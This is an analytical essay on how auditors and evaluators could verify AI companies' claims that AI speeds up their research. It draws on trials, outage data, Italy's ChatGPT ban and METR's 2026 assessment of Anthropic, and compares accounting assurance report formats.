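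Even a perfect trial of individual tasks wouldn't measure a developer's overall speedup. In May, METR (2026) gave an example in which AI cuts the time for certain tasks by 80 percent, making them five times as fast. Those tasks have a weight of only about 11 percent in total output. Under a standard economic assumption about how people shift effort toward the faster tasks, total output rises by around 17 percent. If people kept the same mix of tasks, it would rise by just under 10 percent.

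METR says the 17 percent could be too low or too high. The calculation uses a list of old tasks, so it misses new things that people do because AI has made them easier. But the 80 percent comes from requests that people chose to give to Claude, and those are probably the parts of their jobs where it helps most.

Company data show that engineers can write much more code without completing many more tasks. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms using records of code, project tasks and meetings from January 2021 to March 2026. After firms adopted AI agents, their engineers added 30 percent more lines of code. Completed project tasks rose only slightly, by an amount that could have been due to chance, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12 percent. The tasks don't seem to have become larger either.

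Chen and Stratton found that code review had become a bottleneck. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. A trial that timed only the writing of code would have missed this. (METR's first trial did include the time that developers spent on revisions after review, but not the reviewers' own time.)

Another study found that the gain shrank even more between coding and finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang report in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* that AI tools raised developers' coding activity by up to 180 percent, but the number of projects by only 50 percent and releases by 30 percent.

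Most of these firms aren't AI companies, and an AI developer that uses agents to review code might keep more of the gain. But AI research has its own bottlenecks. Goals are ambiguous, and it can take a long time to learn whether a new algorithm improves a model, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out. An assessor could therefore accept a trial's finding of a speedup of 2 on coding tasks and still have good reason to reject a company-wide figure of 2.

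### When no later event will settle the figure

Auditors can sometimes check an estimate against a later event, such as the repayment of a loan, but no company will later repeat the year's research without AI.

An outage is the closest everyday substitute for a randomized trial. If a company's AI models go down for a day, the same staff have to work on the same projects without them. Suppose they normally produce 10 units of work a day and produce only 4 during the outage. That suggests a speedup of 2.5. But if they put off the work that AI does best and produce 13 units the next day, they have made up 3 of the 6 lost units. Counting those, the outage day's output was 7 units, which suggests a speedup of about 1.4.

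An outage can also make the speedup look too large. People who have worked with AI for two years may have forgotten how to do some things by hand, and their software may assume that an agent is available. They would then do worse during an outage than if AI had never existed. An assessor should therefore decide in advance how many days to count and which output to measure, and look at several outages instead of the most dramatic one.

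A much longer interruption began around the start of April 2023, when Italy banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns. *Beyond Code* (2025) compared software developers in Italy with similar developers elsewhere and found that the ban reduced the Italians' productivity by 6.4 percent. After Italy lifted the ban, their productivity was no longer significantly different from its level before the ban, which makes it more likely that the ban caused the drop.

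A 6.4 percent loss, averaged over everyone in the Italian group, implies a speedup of 1.07 (1 ÷ 0.936). That group includes people who had never used ChatGPT. If only a third of them used it, the loss among users was about 19 percent and their speedup was about 1.24. Some users may also have evaded the ban, which would make the measured loss too small.

Other researchers studied the same ban and got a different result. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) compared users of the coding site GitHub in Italy with those in Austria, France and Spain, in the week before and the week after the ban. According to the review *AI and jobs* (2025), experienced developers' overall productivity didn't change, but they became slightly slower at simple tasks like debugging.

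The choice of output measure may explain some of the difference. The preferred measure in an earlier study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), was the number of software releases, while the 2024 study also used measures such as lines of code per merged change. An assessor should copy the 2024 study's check on whether people were active on GitHub at different times of day after the ban, because a fall in output could simply mean that they were working fewer hours.

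### Restricted access and delayed adoption

AI companies sometimes restrict their own researchers' access to models, and these restrictions may be useful natural experiments. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI required researchers to run its Astra model in more secure environments because early evidence suggested it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing power used for training and experiments on Astra-class models fell 59.2 percent. The amount used for other models rose 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the drop.

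By those figures, total use fell by only about 2 percent. A reader could conclude from Astra alone that research had slowed dramatically, or from the total alone that nothing had happened, but neither figure measures research output. The researchers may have found equally good uses for the chips, or they may have used them for experiments they had previously considered not worth running.

These restrictions also affected which models people could train and experiment on. The figures don't measure how the help researchers got from coding agents changed, so they can't be converted into a speedup. To estimate one, an assessor would need a period when the agents were unavailable but the research could otherwise continue as normal. OpenAI's July restrictions wouldn't qualify either, because the company paused some of its training at the same time.

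Delayed adoption is more useful because some teams get a tool while others are still waiting for it. Chen and Stratton used this approach across firms. Suppose firms that adopt AI agents in spring increase their output by 15 percent by autumn, while firms that haven't adopted them yet increase theirs by 9 percent. The estimated effect is the difference, 6 percentage points. This assumes both groups' output would have grown at the same rate without the agents.

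Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because firms spend very different amounts of time on security checks, legal approval and pilots, for reasons mostly unrelated to their growth. The assumption would be harder to defend inside an AI company, where managers would probably give a new model first to the teams with the most urgent or promising work. Those teams might have sped up anyway.

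A company could fix this by drawing lots for the order in which teams get each new model. It often has to limit access at first anyway, so the draw might add little delay. The assessor could watch the draw and compare the teams for a few weeks. As in METR's newest trial, the result would show how much the new model speeds up work compared with the old one, rather than with no AI. With so few teams, the company would have to repeat the draw for several models to learn much.

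### Checking forecasts against later progress

An assessor can check a company's speedup figure by comparing the progress it implies with the progress that follows. Suppose a company's models normally gain 10 points a year on a capability index, and the company says that AI has raised its overall pace of progress by half. It should expect a gain of about 15 points over the next year. If computing power grows as usual and the models gain only 11, the company would need to explain the shortfall.

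A gain of 15 points would be weaker evidence in the company's favor, because a lucky discovery or a large purchase of chips could also produce one. The evidence also arrives late, as METR points out, because people can observe progress only after it shows up in a model. A company that overstated its speedup in March could easily have published two newer figures by then.

Existing forecasts are too vague to provide much of a test. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), experts and people with strong forecasting records gave an 8 to 20 percent chance in August 2025 that effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would start growing three times as fast by 2029. If that doesn't happen, forecasts of 8 percent and 20 percent will both look about right. Companies should instead record specific predictions and the assumptions about computing power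 behind them. After a few years, an assessor could check whether a company's predictions usually turn out too high, much as auditors do with past valuations.

Later progress may be a better test of the assumptions used to calculate a speedup than of the speedup itself. In some economic models, extra research labor does little good without more chips. For example, if a model caps the research speedup from labor alone at 1.5x, a doubling of research speed caused by labor alone would refute it.

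Davidson (2026) makes this kind of argument in *Updates from METR report*, after METR's November assessment of Anthropic. Davidson thinks AI labor has already roughly doubled the speed of research without running short of computing power, which would rule out the strictest of these models. Computing power could still become a bottleneck later. Davidson also attributes some of the recent speedup to AI progress having become easier, for example through reinforcement learning. The more of the speedup this explains, the less we can infer from the doubling about the value of extra labor.

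## A case from 2026: METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic

No assessor has yet signed an opinion on a speedup figure. The nearest thing is METR's examination of Anthropic, which led to two reports on November 5, 2026. In one, METR estimated how much faster Anthropic is improving its models than it used to, and how much of the increase is due to AI. In the other, it reviewed what Anthropic had told the public on the subject in August.

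### What METR could see

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 and put in about as much time as two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed employees about 15 times. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens (the units in which developers meter model use), and METR used most of them to analyze the data.

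METR saw a lot of data that outsiders never see. The list that Mowshowitz quotes includes benchmark scores for internal models, measurements from training runs, the computing power used for each kind of training, Anthropic's own analyses of AI speedup, and forecasts for a future model. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR also reviewed staffing data and employee surveys.

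Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR could therefore read an unreleased model's scores but couldn't rerun the tests. It still got more access than it had expected.

The arrangement became more formal while METR was there. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Six METR employees got company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

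METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. These terms were better than those for a review that METR had published two weeks earlier. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on a single internal document, and Anthropic could veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions to that review but made many in November, and METR reported that these covered a majority of the evidence it had found most informative.

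### How much faster the models are improving

METR's main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025. If scores had been rising by 10 points a year and then began rising by 19 points a year, the new pace would be 1.9 times the earlier one.

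| Basis | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analyzing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment, including redacted evidence | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval is too narrow for most purposes. Brinsa notes that it covers the uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 arises largely because the index needs an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. METR said most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so an auditor would have little reason to exclude them from a range.

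METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4 when it included other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the later rise is only a correction. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the comparison with their scores misleading. The public evidence isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

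The speedup also depends on which earlier period is used as the baseline. Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a while before late 2025, which makes the later pace look more impressive by comparison. Suppose the company had progressed at 12 points a year for an extended period and then slowed to 10. A later pace of 19 would be 1.9 times the slower rate but only about 1.6 times the faster one. Anthropic's safety policy guards against this by using the company's fastest extended rate as one of the comparisons.

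Scores from unreleased models strengthened the case for a lasting change. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump with Mythos Preview, after which Anthropic continued at its usual pace. Recent internal models make that explanation less plausible, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9. But these scores, the strongest evidence for a trend rather than a jump, came from the company being assessed, and nobody outside it can check them.

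METR based its final judgment on more than the index. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The other evidence doesn't seem to have narrowed the uncertainty much, since the final range of 1.3 to 3 is nearly as wide as the range METR got by varying the analysis. That evidence may have done more to convince METR that the acceleration was real than to establish its size.

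### How much of the increase is due to AI

Faster progress can come from better AI help, but also from more staff, more chips or a good new idea. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't explain the increase. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. METR called this judgment substantially uncertain.

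The interviews show why AI's share of the speedup was hard to estimate. One Anthropic researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share, so METR couldn't simply adopt management's estimate. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't on the project, notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the speedup to AI.

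If both numbers are right, AI has made progress 1.72 times as fast, not 1.9 times. In the earlier example, the index used to rise 10 points a year and now rises 19. AI accounts for 80 percent of the 9-point increase, or 7.2 points. Adding that to the old pace gives 17.2 points a year, which is 1.72 times the old pace.

Researchers often treat the causes of growth as multiplying each other instead of adding up. In that case, AI's share belongs in the exponent:

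AI's factor = 1.9^0.8 = 1.67

All other causes together then account for a factor of 1.9^0.2, or about 1.14, and the two factors multiply back to 1.9.

A speedup figure instead compares today's pace with what it would be without AI. Under the additive version, removing AI's 7.2 points leaves 11.8 points a year, so the speedup is 19 divided by 11.8, or 1.61. Under the multiplicative version it is still 1.67. These differences are small next to METR's uncertainty. If the overall factor is 1.3 instead of 1.9, AI's multiplicative factor falls to 1.23, and if it is 3, AI's factor rises to 2.41. If AI caused only half of a 1.9-fold acceleration, its factor is 1.38.

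The 1.67 figure could also understate AI's total effect, because Anthropic's staff were already using AI before October 2025. If AI was making progress 10 percent faster in that earlier period, the speedup compared with no AI at all is about 1.84 (1.67 × 1.1). If it was making progress 20 percent faster, the speedup is about 2.0. Comparing the two periods doesn't show how much AI was already helping in the first one, so METR's numbers don't establish whether AI has doubled Anthropic's pace of progress.

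### The staff polls

Anthropic's employees gave a much higher number for their own work. In informal Slack polls, they voted with emoji reactions on how much the most capable internal model sped them up. The average in October was about 12 times, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

That seems about right, because nobody knows who saw the polls and ignored them, and voters could presumably see how colleagues had voted. The difference between the 12 and the median of 4 from Anthropic's March poll also doesn't show that the gain tripled, because the method, the question and the model had all changed.

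The result is hard to use even if everyone answered honestly. Greenblatt's conversion from researcher uplift to overall progress implies that an uplift of 12 would make overall progress nearly three times as fast, at the top of what METR considered believable. Under the same conversion, an AI factor of 1.67 would require an uplift of only about 3.5. But Cotra, whose own conversion puts the uplift needed for a lasting doubling at around 10, finds the polls fit METR's result surprisingly well. The same 12 can therefore count as a large exaggeration or as corroboration, depending on the conversion. Nobody has measured that conversion, so an assessor should not give the figure much weight either way.

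### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's other report concerns a statement that Anthropic had already made. Anthropic published its second Risk Report on August 14, covering the period to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The public version, as Brinsa quotes it, said AI had significantly sped up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". That factor mattered because the company's safety policy imposes extra duties if the pace of progress doubles and the doubling is substantially due to AI.

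METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic was less sure. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." According to Brinsa, METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

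METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but disagreed about the threshold, which it thought those models had plausibly crossed.

An auditor would recognize the situation. Suppose a company owes $300 million and has promised its bank that its debt won't exceed 3 times its yearly earnings. It reports earnings of $101 million, so the ratio is 2.97, within the limit. But those earnings depend on an estimate that customers will claim $10 million under warranty. If the right number is $12 million, earnings are $99 million, the ratio is 3.03, and the bank can demand its money back.

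A $2 million error would be too small to matter in most audits of a company that size, but here it determines whether the company is in default. The auditor would test the warranty estimate much harder than usual, ask whether management had changed its method, and look for other judgments that also helped keep the ratio below 3. If a warranty cost of $12 million was also reasonable, the auditor couldn't simply call the $10 million estimate wrong, but would want the accounts to disclose how close the company was to its limit.

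Anthropic's indicator was also 0.03 below its limit, but the uncertainty around it was far larger. The confidence interval on METR's later benchmark estimate was 1.3 wide, more than 40 times the 0.03 margin, although the indicator and the estimate measure somewhat different things. No available method could have shown whether the true value was above or below 2.

There is a reasonable case for what Anthropic wrote. Its central estimate was below 2, and it expected the true figure to be lower still. The 1.97 came from one indicator, and a company shouldn't have to treat its highest indicator as its best estimate. Anthropic also publicly disclosed that it had become less confident because its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate, as Benzinga (2026) reported. (A test saturates when models score so well that it can no longer detect improvement.) The blog post *Anthropic's August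 2026 Risk Report* (2026) described the "low" rating for this risk as carrying noticeably less conviction than before.

Anthropic also deserves credit for letting the discrepancy become public. It gave METR the private version and could have redacted the comparison. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz had already praised the company for disclosing a lot in August that it didn't have to, some of it alarming.

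Still, the public statement left out the information readers most needed. "Not yet by a factor of 2" could describe 1.2 or 1.97, and a regulator might react very differently to the two. The private text already contained almost exactly the disclosure an auditor would have asked for: the estimate is just under 2, it is more likely too high than too low, and the true value could plausibly be above 2. Publishing this would probably not have revealed any research secrets.

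METR (2026) had raised a related issue in its May review of Anthropic's February report, objecting that the company's overall argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. By August, Anthropic was discussing acceleration directly, so the criticism may have had some effect.

In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, according to Cotra, and within days it declared the threshold met. Anthropic had newer models by then, so this doesn't prove that the August statement was wrong. METR's review is more relevant because it concerns the models that existed in July.

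### Measured against an audit

METR didn't call its work an audit, and the comparison shows how much would have to change before anyone could.

METR's main assessment differs most from an audit in its criteria. An auditor compares management's number with rules that somebody else wrote. METR had to decide for itself what to measure, over which period and with which index, and it used Anthropic's index. Another capable team could have made different choices and reported 1.4. Before the assessment came out, Cotra (2026) had warned in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "auditing" was premature, because AI companies don't make structured, standardized claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify. The review of the August report came closer to an attestation, since Anthropic had made a definite statement and its safety policy set a threshold, though a vague one.

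METR's access was in some ways better than an auditor's, since few auditors spend eleven weeks asking researchers how they work. But an auditor who can't get an important record can refuse to give an opinion, which causes the company serious problems with its regulator and investors. If Anthropic declined a request, METR could only report the refusal. METR's hours were also modest for a company this size, equal to one person working for a little over half a year.

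A more basic difference is that auditors plan for the possibility that management is lying, and METR has said that it does not. In the 2025 pilot described in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR its drafts in both redacted and unredacted form, so METR could judge whether the redactions were justified. METR considered the exercise a real step toward rigorous outside scrutiny, but wrote at the time that its practices "would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review".

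The 2026 assessment had far better access, but much of it still depended on what Anthropic supplied. A company's progress would look faster if it left a disappointing unreleased model out of the data, and slower if it left out its best one. An auditor would test for this by comparing the list of models with the computing records, since a large training run that matches no listed model needs an explanation. METR had data on training compute, so it may have been able to make a similar comparison.

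Dates need the same care. METR placed unreleased models on its timeline by the day they became available to most Anthropic employees. That is a sensible choice, but a difference of one month can noticeably change the measured rate of progress. If a model scores 12 points higher than the one before it, the rate is 24 points a year if it arrived six months later, and about 21 if it arrived seven months later. An assessor could settle the date from access logs in an hour or so. Nobody has suggested that Anthropic manipulated any of this, but an assessor needs positive evidence before signing an opinion.

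### Whether METR is independent

Anthropic defines an independent evaluator as one that holds no equity in the company and doesn't depend on it financially or operationally. Audit firms take fees from the companies they audit, but METR took none from Anthropic. The free tokens are a small exception. Because of them, METR probably did some of its analysis of Anthropic's data with Anthropic's models, so a sample of that work would be worth checking by other means.

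Personal ties are a bigger concern. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research center that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Accountants who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally have to step aside, and Gyges thinks the same rules might require METR to do so. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

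The objection about authority is hard to answer. METR was there because Anthropic invited it, and an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that other critics have attacked evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI risk is common. That closeness would presumably bias METR toward finding danger, while friendship with Anthropic's staff might bias it toward reassurance.

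METR contradicted Anthropic on whether the July models had crossed the threshold, which a captured evaluator would have had good reason to avoid. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team also had not expected substantial acceleration, so it wasn't simply confirming what it already believed. This is some evidence of good faith, but independence rules exist so that readers don't have to infer an assessor's motives from its results. Such rules would require METR to keep people with close ties to Anthropic off the team and to disclose how it had checked for those ties.

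### From "well-specified tasks" to headlines

METR worded its conclusion carefully. It limited the conclusion to well-specified tasks, gave the baseline period, disclosed that the team was not unanimous, and said which values wouldn't surprise it. An audit opinion follows a standard form, so it includes only one of these details, the period.

Much of that care was lost within a day or so. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, but left out METR's restriction to well-specified tasks. The restriction matters because benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, and deciding what to research next isn't such a task. Even Cotra, who read the report closely, said the comparison was with the previous twelve months, although METR's baseline covered nineteen. Standard wording helps because readers learn what it means and reporters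 have less to paraphrase.

### The redacted evidence

Audit clients also keep information confidential. Readers of a bank's accounts, for example, never see its loan files. But regulators' inspectors can later examine the auditor's records, and nobody has the power to examine METR's.

METR did what it could about this by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and by telling readers where redactions mattered. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. That makes the redactions a bigger problem, because a second expert might have read the same evidence differently. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

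Redaction on this scale isn't inevitable. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four AI companies, METR could state that it knew of no redacted information important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it. But that report concerned the risk of AI agents acting against their developers, which a company can discuss without explaining how it trains its best models.

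Anthropic's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for its safety policy, conceded that outsiders would find it harder to verify METR's findings, according to Brinsa. But he defended the redactions, arguing that the missing details were commercially sensitive and that competitors could use them to speed up their own research. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. His argument for the redactions is serious, because publishing such details could make the problem worse if AI progress is already too fast. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would make the same argument, and readers can't tell how much of the missing material fits Anthropic's description.

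Reactions differed mainly over whether the assessment was worth the redactions. Brinsa complained that the public got the conclusion without the evidence, and worried that oversight has to happen in the time between an advance inside a company and its public disclosure. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but preferred a redacted report to none.

The most consequential gap may be in the forecast. METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers would need that analysis to check the forecast, which matters because a company can cross its safety threshold because of what it expects as well as what it has observed.

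Those pages could be checked without being published. Mowshowitz endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would at least show the full report to people the company didn't choose. A technical body would probably check it better than a congressional committee. If CAISI's staff had the unredacted report and METR's notes, they could rerun the index with other assumptions, see whether the hidden evidence supports the 80 percent, and publish only whether they agreed.

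## What an assessor could sign

Suppose an AI company publishes a report that states, "From July to September, AI made our progress 1.6 times as fast as it would have been without AI." The company sets out its definitions and method on pages 3 to 9, and its safety policy imposes extra duties if the true figure is 2 or more. It wants an independent signature. Accountants could offer several kinds of report, but readers would learn almost nothing about the 1.6 figure from some of them.

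Accountants in many countries would do this work under the IAASB's *International Standard on Assurance Engagements (ISAE) 3000 (Revised)*. In the United States, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) has separate standards for examinations (reasonable assurance), reviews (limited assurance) and agreed-upon procedures. RSM's *Response Template for Exposure Draft of Proposed SSAE* shows that the AICPA has proposed revising the standards for examinations and reviews.

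### Reasonable and limited assurance

An assessor giving reasonable assurance might write:

> In our opinion, the company calculated its reported speedup of 1.6, in all material respects, according to the definitions and method on pages 3 to 9.

To sign this sentence, the assessor would have to test the data, method and assumptions, and find that 1.6 lies within the range the evidence supports. The sentence does not mean that 1.6 is the true speedup. The company could also follow its own method and still leave out something important, such as a good chance that the true figure is above 2.

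The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) include separate wording for compliance criteria and fair presentation criteria. A company meets compliance criteria by doing only what they require, but fair presentation also requires it to add whatever else readers need to get a fair picture. A speedup figure needs fair presentation, because Anthropic could satisfy a narrow rule by reporting "not yet by a factor of 2" without disclosing that its estimate was just below 2.

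Accountants sign opinions on individual figures. IRBA's *Illustrative auditor's report on selected key performance indicators*, from South Africa's audit regulator, is a template for an opinion on figures that a company calculates by its own criteria for a sustainability report. Such an opinion could cover a mining company's water consumption, which the mine measures with meters. No AI company has a comparable way to measure how fast its research would have gone without AI.

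For limited assurance, the sentence might be:

> Our work was much less extensive than an examination. We found nothing to suggest that the company departed materially from its published definitions and method in calculating the speedup of 1.6.

Limited assurance reduces the assessor's work, not the uncertainty in the figure, so high uncertainty is not a reason to choose it. It suits a figure that somebody could check thoroughly if readers were willing to pay for the work. The accounting firm MHA gives the same conditions for limited and reasonable assurance, including suitable criteria and properly managed internal processes, so a company with no workable definition of speedup would fail at either level. Even in a limited engagement, an assessor who hears that staff kept their longest tasks out of the trial can't ignore it.

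A combined report would be more useful, and the IAASB also provides an example of one. The assessor could give reasonable assurance on the company's computing costs and experiment counts, and limited assurance on the speedup. The company would then have to avoid advertising the whole report as "independently assured".

### Reports that give no opinion on the speedup

In an agreed-upon procedures report, the assessor performs specific checks and lists the results:

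> We compared 200 of the trial's 800 task records with the company's activity logs, found that 7 differed by more than an hour, and express no opinion or conclusion on the speedup.

Under the PCAOB's *AT Section 201*, the people who will use the report agree on the procedures with the accountant and take responsibility for whether those procedures are sufficient. (The AICPA's newer standard no longer requires users to take that responsibility.) This could work well for a government body like CAISI, which could ask for the checks it wanted. Chan and colleagues suggest sharing some sensitive measurements only with auditors or key officials, and such a report would be a practical way to do that. The report would be much less suitable for the public, because few readers would know that the 200 records were the easy part, or which other checks the company had declined to pay for.

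An assessor could also give an opinion on the measuring process alone:

> In our opinion, the company's controls were effective from July to September in ensuring that it assigned tasks at random, kept every result and followed its published method.

Accountants already give similar opinions on payroll firms and data centers, so that the auditors of those companies' customers can rely on the companies' controls. This opinion is relatively easy to support because the assessor doesn't need a range for the speedup. But a well-run trial can still produce the wrong result if the people with the most to gain from AI refuse to take part.

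Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates for their AI management systems under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. According to Bodkin and colleagues, that standard covers whether management processes exist, not whether staff understand their work. Bodkin and colleagues propose asking the people responsible for a piece of research to explain it to an auditor without AI help. The same test would be useful for a speedup figure. If Claude wrote the analysis and nobody at the company can explain how it adjusts for harder tasks, the company does not effectively control the result, even if it is correct.

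### The assessor's own estimate

Instead of judging the company's figure, the assessor could publish one:

> We estimate a speedup of 1.6, consider any value from 1.2 to 2.3 reasonable, and cannot say whether it was 2 or more.

American accountants can do something close to this in a direct examination, which the AICPA recently added to its standards. CPA Academy explains that the accountant measures the subject against suitable criteria without getting a statement about it from the company. The accountant must understand why the client wants this service and how it will use the report.

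METR's November assessment of Anthropic is the closest existing example, though METR had no outside criteria and isn't an accounting firm. The PCAOB's *AT Section 101* covers only reports by certified public accountants, but other competent assessors can use ISAE 3000 if they meet ethical and quality rules at least as strict as those for accountants. An accounting firm might sign and rely on a group like METR for the technical work, but the two would then face the same coordination problems as auditors and valuation specialists.

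The assessor's own estimate is the most informative of these reports, because only this one shows both the range and whether it contains the limit. But if the company adopts the estimate as its own figure, the same assessor can't independently attest it the following year.

### A range that contains the limit

METR would not have been surprised by a true acceleration of 1.3 or 3. If an assessor tested a company's speedup figure against that range, 1.4 and 2.9 would both pass, although only 1.4 is below the limit of 2. A company that wanted to avoid extra duties could report 1.9, and the assessor would have no reason to object under the range test.

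To sign the statement "the speedup is below 2", the assessor needs the entire range to be below 2. Suppose, for now, that the limit applies to the quantity a randomized trial measures, and that the trial gives an estimate of 1.6. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, must then be small enough to keep the top of the 95 percent interval below 2. Statisticians calculate this with logarithms because errors in ratios multiply:

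largest standard error = ln(2 ÷ 1.6) ÷ 1.96 = 0.223 ÷ 1.96 = 0.114

METR's follow-up trial shows that this is achievable. For its 47 new developers, the 95% interval for the ratio of time with AI to time without it was 0.85 to 1.09. On a log scale, that interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard error was ln(1.09 ÷ 0.85) ÷ 3.92, or about 0.063. The standard error for the 10 returning developers was about 0.144, which is too large, but 16 similar developers would probably have been enough.

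The requirement gets much stricter near the limit. The last column assumes that each additional developer provides as much information as METR's 47 did.

| Estimated speedup | Largest standard error that supports "below 2" | Developers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.114 | 15 |
| 1.8 | 0.054 | 66 |
| 1.9 | 0.026 | About 280 |
| 1.97 | 0.008 | About 3,200 |

METR derived a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. A trial with 3,200 developers is not realistic, so at that figure an assessor could honestly report only that nobody can tell whether the company is above or below the limit.

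Bias is a harder problem than chance. With a standard error of 0.063, an estimate of 1.6 has an interval from 1.4 to 1.8. If the trial understates the speedup by more than about 10 percent, the true figure could be above 2. In the earlier example, a developer withheld a tenth of her tasks, and the trial showed no speedup when the true one was about 1.4. A bias of that size would make a speedup of 2.2 look like 1.6. Adding more developers who did the same would narrow the interval without correcting the bias.

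Converting researcher uplift to overall progress adds more uncertainty, which no trial of individual tasks could resolve. Even if a company knew that its researcher uplift was exactly 4, overall progress could be anywhere from 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast under the exponents on labor that Greenblatt considers plausible.

But an assessor could give a useful answer when the figure is far from the limit. Even with the highest exponent Greenblatt considers plausible, doubling overall progress takes an uplift of about 3.7. If a company's estimated uplift were 2.5, a standard error of 0.2 would keep the interval below 3.7. Both of METR's groups had smaller standard errors than that. The assessor would still have to rule out a large bias and accept the formula, but the estimate could be off by much more without changing the answer.

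A safety policy could also deal with a wide range by imposing its duties unless an assessor can sign "below 2". An assessor with a range of 1.3 to 3 could not sign that, so the duties would apply. This would burden a company whose true figure was 1.5, but it would also give the company a good reason to pay for a better trial. If the duties applied only once somebody proved the speedup was above 2, a company would benefit from weak evidence.

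### When the estimate is the whole subject

Auditors accept ranges several times wider than materiality partly because their opinion covers the accounts as a whole. If the fund that owns the software company has $5 billion of assets, the auditor's $75 million range for the company is 1.5 percent of the fund's assets, and most of the rest may be listed shares with quoted prices. A statement about a speedup covers only the speedup, so a range of 1.3 to 3, whose top is more than twice its bottom, applies to everything in the statement.

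This also means the assessor can't deal with one bad number the way an auditor usually does. An auditor who can't get enough evidence about the software company can give a qualified opinion, and investors still learn something about the rest of the fund. A qualified opinion on the speedup figure would be useless because it would exclude the only figure being assessed. The assessor would have to refuse to give a conclusion, or give an adverse one if the evidence showed that the statement was materially wrong.

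METR's May review of Anthropic's February risk report resembled an adverse conclusion. It rejected the company's evidence but agreed that the risk was very low. Similarly, a regulator who reads that a company has not supported a speedup figure of 1.6 has not learned that the figure is wrong.

An assessor could restore some of the context by attesting a speedup figure together with the countable metrics that Chan and colleagues propose. The range would be no narrower, but the assessor could give firm conclusions on the counted figures.

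### What the company should disclose

The accounting rules for Level 3 values offer a good model for the notes to a speedup figure. Suppose the company's 1.6 came from a randomized trial that gave a researcher uplift of 3.2, which it converted to overall progress with Greenblatt's formula, holding computing power constant. It could publish a table like this one, with invented inputs:

| Item | Value used | Reasonable range | Resulting speedup | Change since last quarter |
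|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Randomized trial, then Greenblatt's formula | Not applicable | 1.60 | Same method; speedup up from 1.45 |
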